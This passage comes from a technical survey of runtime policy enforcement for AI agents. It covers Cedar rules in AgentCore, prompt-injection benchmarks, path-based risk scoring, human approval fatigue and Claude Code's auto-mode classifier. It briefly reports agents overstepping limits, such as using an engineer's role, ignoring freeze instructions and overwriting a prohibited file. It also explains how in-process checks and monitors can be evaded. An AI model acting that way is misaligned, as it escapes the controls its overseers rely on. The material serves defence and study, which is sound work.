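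AWS's *Schema constraints* limits rules to checking the caller, the tool, the gateway and the tool's inputs. It omits the current time, but AWS's guide to time-based rules includes it, so the list is probably out of date. AgentCore supplies two of the four conditions in an activation policy.

| Condition | Who supplies it | What the rule reads | A likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | AgentCore | The caller's role or the details in its token | An agent uses an engineer's credentials |
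| Environment | The organisation | The gateway, or an added input | Someone connects a production tool to the development gateway |
| Time | AgentCore | The current time in UTC | Local office hours shift with daylight saving |
| Incident status | The organisation | An added input | The incident tracker is wrong, late or unavailable |

The model cannot change the identity, because the gateway takes it from the credentials. But an agent that uses an engineer's role, as Kiro reportedly did, gets the engineer's permissions here as well.

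The example rules handle the environment by giving production its own gateway. The company could instead use one gateway and a deployment tool with an "environment" input, but then the model would fill in the value the rule checks. An agent acting on the false assumption that it was in staging, like the one at PocketOS, would enter "staging", and the rule would allow the call.

Rules can check the time without an outside data feed, but AgentCore does not convert time zones. Nine in the morning in New York is 14:00 UTC in winter and 13:00 in summer, so a rule for office hours is off by an hour for part of the year unless someone edits it. AWS's guide lists functions for dates and times of day but none for days of the week, so Bakal's weekday window would need a list of permitted dates or a value supplied from outside.

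Cedar can't look anything up, so the request it checks must already include the incident status. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes how a company can add such information with an interceptor, which is its own code that runs before the policy check. In AWS's example, an insurance company bars users in the European Union from opening individual claims. The interceptor looks up the user's location and adds it to the tool's inputs, and a Cedar rule forbids the call if the location is "EU". An interceptor could add the status from an incident tracker in the same way. Rules can refer only to inputs that the tool declares, so the deployment tool would need an input for incident status. The model might fill in that input itself, so the interceptor must overwrite it on every call.

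### Missing, wrong and late facts

In AWS's example, a user can gain access because their location is missing. The sample code labels a user "UNKNOWN" if it has no location for them. One rule forbids access to individual claims from "EU", another forbids all access from "RESTRICTED", and a broad permit rule covers everyone else. A European user who is missing from the lookup table could therefore open individual claims.

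An incident rule written on the same pattern would forbid deployments when the status is "major", and would allow them whenever the tracker was down. It is safer to put the condition in the permit rule and require an explicit all-clear:

```
when {
  context.input has incident &&
  context.input.incident == "none"
}
```

If the status is missing, no permit rule matches and the engine refuses the call. A broken tracker therefore stops every deployment, including one that would repair the tracker, so people need another way to make that change. Some policy engines refuse incomplete requests regardless of the rules. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) tested one such engine in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Several persuaded the model, but this did not change the engine's decisions. About 7% of the engine's refusals were for requests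 with missing or malformed information.

Either version of the rule fails if the tracker is updated late. If an outage begins at 11:00 and nobody declares it until 11:12, deployments continue for twelve minutes. If the interceptor saves time by reusing each lookup result for five minutes, deployments may continue until 11:17.

The facts can also change after the check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) lists five security flaws, since fixed, in which something changed between an approval and the action it was supposed to cover. In one, the agent program OpenClaw carried out a queued action even though its policy had become stricter while the action waited. A gateway that checks a deployment at 10:59 has the same problem if the deployment tool queues the job and starts it at 11:20.

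Instead of using the feed, a company can change the rules when an incident begins. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule for emergencies, maintenance and incident response that forbids every call through a gateway. The rule takes effect at once and overrides every permit rule. But someone has to add it and later remove it, and it also stops an agent from reading the logs that might explain the outage.

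Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine with its own language, Rego, is an alternative to Cedar. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) uses it in the AAM/5C model, a reference design for large computer systems run partly by agents. The model requires an enforcement point to verify an authorisation before any agent acts, and the sample Rego policy governs a price change. Goujon presents the design as conceptual and reports no measurements. Like Cedar rules, Rego rules that depend on incident status need someone to supply it accurately.

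### Errors in writing the rules

AgentCore lets an administrator describe a rule in English and have a language model draft it in Cedar. Software then checks that the tools and inputs in the draft exist, and uses mathematical analysis to look for logical errors, such as a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", which no request can satisfy. The analysis can also detect conflicts between rules, such as one that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another that forbids all refunds below $500 for the same customers. Before an administrator changes a rule, the analysis can check whether the new version allows more than the old one.

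The analysis cannot establish that a rule is the one the administrator wanted. *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar condition requires an amount below 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The analysis would not flag this rule, because it is logically sound.

*AutoCedar* (2026) measures how often machine-written rules match the intended ones. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, a language model that wrote Cedar policies directly produced one equivalent to the correct policy 66.0% of the time. The rate rose to 89.0% with a system that returned each error to the model for repair and checked the result against a target that people had reviewed, though about one policy in nine still differed from the correct one.

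In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. One instruction, to authenticate customers before doing anything else, became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get started. Their software compares each rule with the tools' definitions, then repairs or discards the defective rules.

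With the remaining rules enforced, the share of the agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The agents had the policy in their instructions and broke it during ordinary work, without being attacked, so this test is closer than most to the SaaStr and PocketOS accidents. Under the rules, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, yet completed its tasks more consistently.

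### Tests against hidden instructions

Most experiments on enforced rules concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a bill. AgentDojo, a common benchmark, covers banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and, in its current form, 949 combinations of a task and an attack. Researchers count how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

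Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, had a language model write the rules for each task as it came up. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. When the list turns out to require reading other emails and posting a summary, the model proposes wider rules. Write A(P) for the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) for the set that the proposed rules would allow. If

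A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then the proposal adds nothing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other proposal needs approval, which was the case for 6% of them. As in Cedar, forbid rules come first and Progent blocks whatever no rule allows.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

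Two tests from late 2026 build on this work. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) wrote the rules themselves and finalised them before the experiment. Yu and colleagues also tried their compiled rules on AgentDojo, and ran Progent on the same banking tasks for comparison.

| System and agent's model | Who wrote the rules | Successful attacks, without and with rules | Loss in ordinary tasks completed |
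|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | A language model, for each task | 39.9% → 1.0% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | The researchers, in advance | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | The researchers, in advance | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points |
| NOMOS, Gemma 4 (banking only) | A language model, from a written policy | 46.5% → 0% | 8.3 points |
| Progent, Gemma 4 (banking only) | A language model, for each task | 46.5% → 5.6% | 16.7 points |

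Enforced rules stopped most attacks in every test, but agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks. The size of that reduction is less certain. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, and their banking results rest on 16 ordinary tasks, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the 8.3-point loss. Under attack, GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of users' tasks with AgentCap's rules and 75.7% without them. Progent did worse in both later comparisons than in its own paper, but developers of rival systems ran those comparisons, and Yu and colleagues used a smaller model to write Progent's rules.

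Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't tailor their rules to particular attacks, but they knew the benchmark's tasks when they wrote them. A company has to write rules for tasks it hasn't seen, so it may not be able to repeat these results.

The most effective rules depended on where an input came from. AgentCap lets the agent pay a recipient whose details appear in the user's request, but not one whose details appear only in a document the agent has read. NOMOS has a similar banking rule, which allows payments only to recipients the user named or has paid before. This rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment the attacker had requested, which the rule allowed because the user had paid the recipient before.

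### What a permitted tool can still do

A rule that considers only the tool's name would miss most of this. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence that removes every tool the task doesn't seem to need. With the simpler defence, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks got through, because the defence could only allow a tool for every purpose or remove it entirely.

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a test in which every violation uses a permitted tool. For example, the agent might transfer too much money or open someone else's record. An agent that didn't know the policy broke it in more than 98% of the cases designed to cause a violation. With the policy in its instructions, the rate fell to between 13% and 15%, but the agent refused about 9% of legitimate requests. A second model, trained to judge each call, reduced violations to about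 8%. Shang and colleagues add that software can check a rule directly when someone has encoded it completely and the necessary facts are available before the call.

Some tools accept inputs that are hard for such a rule to judge. The software company Evil Martians built an assistant into a web application so that users could ask open-ended questions about the application's data. The assistant wrote database queries in SQL to answer them and had read-only access. The company's *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (2026) reports that the assistant could still return confidential peer-review scores.

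Read-only access stops the assistant from changing data but doesn't limit which data it can read. A Cedar rule on the query tool could have checked little, because the tool's input is a piece of text. The rule could reject queries that name the table with the scores, but a query can reach the same information through another table or a saved view, or request only an average.

Evil Martians still let users ask open-ended questions, but made the assistant's database access follow the application's existing permissions. They did this with Action Policy, a Ruby library for writing permissions. The assistant should then return only what the user could already see in the application, however it words the query.

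AWS's insurance example applies the same principle. The interceptor exchanges the user's token for temporary credentials that carry only that user's permissions. The query runs with those credentials, and the data service removes any rows and columns the user may not see. If a policyholder's assistant requests every claim in the database, it receives only the policyholder's own. Cedar controls only whether the user may call the query tool, not which data the tool returns.

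## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

A customer-service agent may need to read the customer database and email suppliers, so its company permits both. If the agent reads a customer's records and then emails them to a supplier, it has leaked data, but a check that looks at each call separately would allow both steps. Standard Cedar rules have this limitation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes judging each action against everything the agent has done so far in its task. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which is developing software of this kind. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

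### The policy function

The paper's term for the sequence of steps an agent has taken is its path. A step may be a call to a language model, the use of a tool or a delegation to another agent, and the path records the input and output of each. Before every new step, a policy engine evaluates all the organisation's rules. Each rule j is a function

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

with four inputs:

- A is the agent, including what the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
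- Pᵢ is the path up to step i. It has nothing to do with P(x), the set of permitted tools.
- s\* is the proposed action, meaning its type and its input. It has no output yet.
- Σ is the shared state, a record of facts about all the organisation's agents.

The result is supposed to be the probability that the action would break the rule. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce the decision.

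The rule for the leaked records gives each data source a sensitivity level. If the proposed action sends data outside the company, the rule returns the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the maximum level on the scale. Any other action scores 0. An email to the supplier therefore scores 0 if the agent sends it before opening the database, but 0.6 if the agent has already read records rated 3 out of 5. The engine keeps a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path.

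The shared state, Σ, helps the engine catch violations that no single path reveals. For example, a bank must maintain an information barrier between staff who know about pending deals and its traders. An advisory agent that has read about a deal might ask a trading agent for help without either agent exceeding its own permissions. If Σ records which side of the barrier the advisory agent has read from, the engine can refuse the request.

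A path ends when the task ends, so a rule that checks paths can miss a leak spread across two tasks. One agent might save a list from a customer database to a shared folder, and another might email the folder's contents the next day without opening the database. To catch this, the sensitivity label has to follow the data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this within a single run. A copy inherits the label of the original, and a merged file is sensitive if either source was. To catch the leak in the example, a company would have to keep these labels after the run ends.

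### Why access control is a special case and a prompt is not a rule

A simple list of permitted tools fits the same function. It returns

π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) = 0 if the type of s\* is on the list for A, and 1 otherwise

and ignores the path, the action's input and the shared state. With both the database read and the external email on the list, each scores 0 in either order.

Ordinary access control can express many of these rules if another component records what the agent has done. Under Hu and colleagues' definition of attribute-based access control, the engine's running values are attributes, so an ordinary rule can read them. For example, a company using AgentCore could have its interceptor track the highest sensitivity level an agent has read and add it to the email tool's inputs. A Cedar rule could then forbid external email when that level is above 2. Kaptein and colleagues conclude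 that no access restriction can enforce a rule about earlier steps, which is true of a fixed list but too strong for attribute-based access control.

A prompt doesn't fit the function at all, because it doesn't evaluate the proposed action. An instruction such as "never email customer data without approval" changes the model's input and so makes some paths less likely, but it can't stop the action if the model proposes it anyway. SaaStr's eleven warnings about the freeze were instructions of this kind. The paper still recommends prompts as one layer of protection, because they make violations rarer.

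### Combining the scores

Several rules may apply to the same action. The engine combines their scores into

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Suppose the agent proposes the email to the supplier after 40 steps. A second rule limits tasks to 100 steps, and its score rises evenly towards that limit. The data rule returns 3/5 = 0.6 and the step rule returns 40/100 = 0.4, so

v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.4) = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76

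The engine compares this with thresholds the organisation has chosen. It then lets the action proceed, pauses it to send the agent a hint or consult a person, or blocks it and ends the task.

Kaptein and colleagues define v as the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, but neither score in this example is a probability. An agent that has used 40 of its 100 steps cannot exceed the limit with its next step. A sensitivity of 3 out of 5 is a rating on a scale someone drew up, and emails with that score might be violations 2% of the time or 90%. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Kyvvu's software treats the scores as severity ratings, and converting them into probabilities would require many past runs in which people had marked the violations.

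Even with true probabilities, the formula is correct only if the violations are independent. If the chances really were 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of at least one violation could range from 0.6, if the less likely violation happens only alongside the other, to 1, if the two never coincide. The formula also counts duplicate rules separately, so if two departments each write the data rule, the email's score on those rules rises from 0.6 to 0.84, although the risk hasn't changed. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the engine might block an action that scores low on every rule. The paper lists this as an open problem. Like AWS, it advises logging a new rule's results before enforcing it.

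Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how the independence assumption can change a decision. An agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and sends the result to an outside vendor. There is a 90% chance that A contains sensitive data, a 10% chance that the redaction fails and a 20% chance that B is sensitive. Under independence, the chance that sensitive data survives in A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that the merged file is sensitive is

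0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

Without the assumption, the worst case is min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks at 30% would send the file under the first calculation and stop it under the second. The difference can be much larger when the agent redacts the same file twice. If the failures were independent, both attempts would fail 1% of the time, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true figure may still be 10%.

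They also compared the two approaches on recorded sequences of terminal commands. When nothing was known about how the risks were related, the calculation that assumed independence caught 83% to 96% of the cases it should have blocked, depending on the threshold. When the files' sensitivities were strongly related, it caught every case, but at the strictest threshold about 39% of its blocks were unnecessary. The other method, which computes a safe upper limit on the risk, caught every case with almost no unnecessary blocks. The comparison favours that method because the researchers also used worst-case limits as the correct answers. The probabilities were also random numbers, not measurements. On long tasks the upper limit can approach 100% even when each risk is small, and an engine that relied on it would then block nearly everything.

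### The risk budget

An organisation may run hundreds of agents and want to limit their total risk. For each task, Kaptein and colleagues take a measure of its usefulness, u, and the combined score at its final step, v_T. The goal is to

maximise E[total u], subject to E[total v_T] ≤ B

where E means the expected value and B is the risk budget. A budget of 0.1 means that the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 violations across the tasks in progress at any moment. With 20 tasks running, that allows an average of 0.005 each.

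The usefulness term is necessary because an engine that blocks every task has zero total risk and satisfies any budget, but its agents complete no work. If a company reports only how far it is below budget, readers can't tell whether its agents are working safely or doing very little.

Severity ratings do not work in this formula. With a limit of 100 steps, the step rule alone returns more than 0.1 after 11 steps, so one harmless task would use up the budget.

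A more basic flaw is that the task's score comes only from its final step. Suppose the customer-service agent sends the records, despite the score of 0.76, and then saves a note to its own files. The note stays inside the company, so the data rule returns 0. The step rule returns 0.41, so the task ends with a score of 0.41, the same as a task of equal length that leaked nothing. The paper describes the score as reflecting the whole path, but this is true only of rules that keep returning a high value after the violation. Recording the highest score of any completed step would be a simple improvement.

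The paper also leaves open which tasks the engine should stop when the budget runs out. Stopping the newest task is easy to automate, but that task might be repairing an outage.

### When to check a fact again

The paper's table of eight example rules marks those that the engine can evaluate once, before a task starts. One of these is a time rule that returns 1 outside the permitted hours for the agent's risk class. The table lists this rule as depending only on A.

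That cannot be right, because A does not include the time. The same agent would score 0 at 15:00 and 1 at 19:00, so the rule isn't a deterministic function of A, as the paper requires. The clock has to be an input, perhaps as part of Σ. Checking once is also not enough, because an agent whose hours end at 17:00 could start a task at 16:30 and still be making changes at 20:00, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths with thousands of steps. Bakal's deployment at 15:55 overran its window in the same way. Some rules are checked only once to save work at each step, but comparing two times takes almost no work.

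The table does not include incident status. It could be part of the shared state, Σ, but the engine updates Σ when agents complete steps, and an outage can begin while every agent is idle. The engine would therefore need a direct feed from the incident tracker.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes other ways work can outlast the conditions under which someone authorised it. After an assistant queues a report for delivery, the recipient's address might change or the approver might withdraw consent before it goes out. A second agent might continue with its part of a plan that the first has abandoned. If a delivery confirmation gets lost, a retry might send the report twice. A check on the call that started the work would miss all of these problems.

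The facts in an activation policy therefore need checking at different moments:

| Fact | How it can change during a task | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Someone revokes its credential, or the agent edits its own instructions | At every call, and after any edit |
| Environment | The task moves from staging to production | At every call, using the resource's own record |
| Time | The permitted hours end | Before each change, allowing time for it to finish |
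| Incident status | An outage begins, worsens or ends | Before each change, and when a queued job starts |
| Approval | The approver withdraws it, or the agent alters the action | Immediately before the approved action |
| Sensitivity of data read | The agent opens a more sensitive source | After each read, and before data leaves the company |

Even frequent checks can miss a violation if their information is out of date. In Kyvvu's software, a change to the shared state may take a moment to reach every check, so two agents on opposite sides of the bank's barrier could act at almost the same time and each pass a check that the other's action should have made it fail. The paper describes this as acceptable for ordinary use and suggests stricter coordination for the most sensitive barriers, though this would slow the agents down.

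### Rules inside the skill and enforcement outside the agent

Bakal would put most rules in the skill, and describes this as a shift "from runtime enforcement to knowledge-time specification", meaning that governance would happen mainly when someone writes the skill instead of when the agent acts. Bakal objects that software enforcing policies around the agent has to anticipate everything the agent might do.

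Kaptein and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that compliance gives verifiable guarantees only when it is enforced, meaning that no action can run without passing through the policy engine. If the agent can choose not to consult the engine, they call compliance voluntary and write that it "should not be mistaken for governance". Checks built into an agent's own code have a similar weakness, since an agent that can write code may be able to write code that avoids them.

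Bakal's approach is most useful for rules about earlier steps, because one step can rule out a later one. Suppose an agent has to prepare a quarterly report and email it to an outside partner. If it opens the customer records first, the email will score at least 0.6, and the engine may block it and end the task after all the work is done. If the skill states the limit, the agent can write the partner's version from public figures before it opens the records. Knowing the limits in advance matters even more under the design in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), where the restrictions on a session can only tighten. If an agent reads a confidential file unnecessarily in its first minute, the added restrictions last for the rest of the session.

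Bakal also limits the case against outside enforcement. The constraints in a skill are "not enforced solely by external guardrails", which leaves room for both external guardrails and the runtime's own limits. Validators may use a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent, and Bakal concedes that some decisions need human judgement that no script can capture. The two papers therefore disagree more about where to put the main effort than about whether to enforce rules. The engine in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* can also guide the agent with a hint, but only after the agent has proposed the wrong action.

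A company can use both by writing each rule in the skill, so that the agent can take it into account when planning, and enforcing it in an engine that the agent cannot avoid. When the two versions differ, the engine's version must prevail, because an agent may have an old copy of the skill, as some of Yahoo's engineers did. Bakal's worry about having to anticipate every behaviour is less serious if the engine refuses any action that no rule permits. Its administrators then have to foresee legitimate work instead of every possible misuse, which is still hard when agents have varied tasks.

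The engine must also be separate from the agent in practice. *AgentKernel* (2026) examines Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which evaluates rules before each tool call but runs as a library inside the agent's own process. Code running in that process could change the rules, skip the check or call a tool directly. *AgentKernel* presents a competing design, which could bias its criticism, but the point applies to any engine built this way. It may also apply to Kyvvu's engine, because Kaptein and colleagues write that agents call it before each step. By their own definition, this is voluntary compliance unless the surrounding software makes the call unavoidable.

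### Tests of rules on sequences

Researchers tested rules of this kind within months, though not the scoring system. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, join the two positions in one system. A language model translates the rules that a skill states in prose into formal rules about the order of events and the data that passes between them. Software outside the agent then checks each proposed call against the run so far. For example, a rule that the agent must validate a file before using it becomes

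always: use(x) ⇒ earlier valid(x)

where x must be the same file in both places. In one recorded run, an agent processing video from a moving car estimated how the camera had moved and used the estimate to identify moving objects. It validated the final output but never the estimate. Every call looked normal on its own, and the output passed its format checks.

VIGIL was compared with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule in the skill and 80 did not. AgentSpec and Progent both judge each action as the agent proposes it.

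| Checker | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model that reads the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent and AgentSpec, the two checkers that judge single actions, missed about half the violations. This is good evidence that some rules require a memory of earlier steps, but the size of the gap with VIGIL depends on the choice of runs. Li and colleagues selected and labelled the runs themselves, looking for skills with enforceable rules. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, Progent and AgentSpec came within about five points of VIGIL on a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms. Because the runs were recordings, the comparison can't show whether an agent would have finished its work after being blocked.

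VIGIL also monitored 216 runs of skills published by companies and open-source projects, with harmless substitutes for outside services. It raised 44 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. In one run the agent overwrote an existing instruction file although the skill prohibited this, which supports the case for enforcement outside the agent. In another, the agent resubmitted jobs to expensive processors without limit because NVIDIA's skill did not set one, so an engine that took its rules only from that skill would have had no limit to enforce.

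*Sapien*, a Google system described by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a new set of rules for each task. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount received. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything else, so instructions hidden in an email can't influence them. When Sapien refuses a call, it notifies the agent and lets it try another approach, whereas in Kaptein and colleagues' scheme a block ends the task.

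With four models, agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it, within a few percentage points. To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a stricter test than counting successful attacks, because a real model might refuse the attacker's instructions or carry them out badly. The rules blocked every such sequence for 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they did so for 62% to 85% of attacks, about twice the share blocked by a list of permitted tools, but 15% to 38% remained possible.

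Both systems give a yes or no answer, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to work this way in practice. The results therefore support rules about the order of actions but provide no evidence for combined scores or risk budgets. The tests also did not cover permitted hours or incident status. Sapien derives its rules from the user's request, and a refund request contains no information about a freeze.

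An engine can evaluate only the steps reported to it. In one of the violations that VIGIL missed, the rule required a check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that did both, and VIGIL received a single call. Agents that write their own code could also combine a database read and an external email in one step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes running the code in a closed environment that reports each operation to the engine as a separate step, but connecting that environment to the engine remains an unsolved engineering problem.

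## Human approval of high-impact actions

When no rule decides whether an agent may act, software can pause the agent and ask a person. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have traditionally done this many times a day, prompting the developer to approve or reject a proposed command. Researchers have studied these prompts closely, sometimes by planting dangerous commands among harmless ones.

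### What makes an action high-impact

The harm an action can do depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it, how much it could damage if it goes wrong (its blast radius), what data it touches and which environment it runs in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a harm scale from 0 to 10 that reflects most of these factors. Overwriting a scratch file in the developer's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

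An action can be serious in one respect and harmless in others. Reading a password file changes nothing and may happen on a laptop, but nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it elsewhere. Sometimes the environment alone decides whether an action needs approval. In Bakal's example, a skill that enlarges a database cluster runs unattended in staging but needs a person's confirmation in production.

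People often disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that practitioners' decisions about an action also depend on whether it fits the task. Software can look up the environment, but it can't easily determine whether "clean up the project" was meant to include deleting a folder.

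### Waiting, deferring and asking above a threshold

A skill in Bakal's framework can make the agent stop and wait for approval, let it set the action aside and do other tasks until the answer arrives, or require approval only when the risk passes a threshold.

Having the agent wait for approval works well when a developer is already at the keyboard. Agents built on AWS's Bedrock service can pause before a chosen function and show the user its name and inputs. The user approving the action is usually the person who asked for the work and wants it finished. For a separate reviewer, AWS recommends a workflow that resumes when the reviewer replies.

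An agent can do other work while an action awaits approval, but that work may change what is being approved. For example, if a manager is reviewing version 4.2 of a website while the agent keeps editing the code, the approval should cover only the code the manager saw.

A threshold reduces the number of approval requests. It works with either waiting or deferral because it determines only whether to ask. Someone still has to estimate the risk and choose the cut-off, and Bakal gives no method for either.

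### What an approval should cover

A prompt that reads "Approve deployment?" doesn't specify which deployment, who may approve it, how long the approval lasts or how many times the agent may use it. A lecture at UT Austin proposes an approval record that specifies all four. The record includes the approver's authenticated identity and a digest, a short code computed from the details of the action. It expires 15 minutes after issue and contains a number that the system accepts only once.

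Suppose a manager approves the deployment of version 4.2 to production at 11:00. The system would treat later requests as follows.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.3 at 11:05 | Refused | The digest has changed |
| Version 4.2 at 11:06 | Allowed | Every detail matches |
| Version 4.2 again at 11:08 | Refused | The agent has already used the approval |
| Version 4.2 for the first time at 11:20 | Refused | The approval expired at 11:15 |
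| Version 4.2 with an approval the agent issued itself | Refused | The agent is not an authorised approver |

The digest protects only the details included in it. If someone can attach the label "4.2" to different code, the approval could cover code nobody reviewed. Adding a fingerprint of the release itself to the digest would prevent this.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, requires an approved call to pass the ordinary rules as well, so a manager's consent cannot override a freeze. A call that fails still uses up its approval. The approver may be prompted again as a result, but an automatic retry cannot repeat an action, such as a payment, that took effect before the error.

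Many coding agents also offer a "don't ask again" option, which lets an approval be reused and stops it from expiring. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. They also want tools to distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a database with one command might reasonably try another.

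### How people answer the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%. Most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge. Users can also avoid the prompts, and 62% have either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

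Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have seen more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are.

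The claim that people miss about a third of risky commands appears to come from a browser game in which players approved or blocked an AI agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and reports that the average player missed about one threat in three. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. Threats are much rarer in real work, so the game probably overstates the share of threats that people catch there.

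The game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored credentials. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project stores under that name. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although the log above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. They also blocked harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output.

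Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among everyone else, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

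Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. The most common kind, reported by 36% of respondents, was for access to the internet and outside services. However, 21% often approved access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review. Careful code review can't make up for this, because an agent that sends a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the code it returns.

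In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review. But 70% of respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that knowing of such problems makes people careless, because the survey relied on self-reports and its sample was not representative of all developers.

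Reviews of finished code show a similar change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue is one explanation, but the agents' code may also have improved.

### Claude Code's automatic mode

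Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may run. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without going through the classifier. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through a quick check that flags anything suspicious. Only flagged actions go through a second, slower check, in which the classifier writes out its reasoning.

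Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

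In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The share of dangerous actions it missed varied from test to test.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
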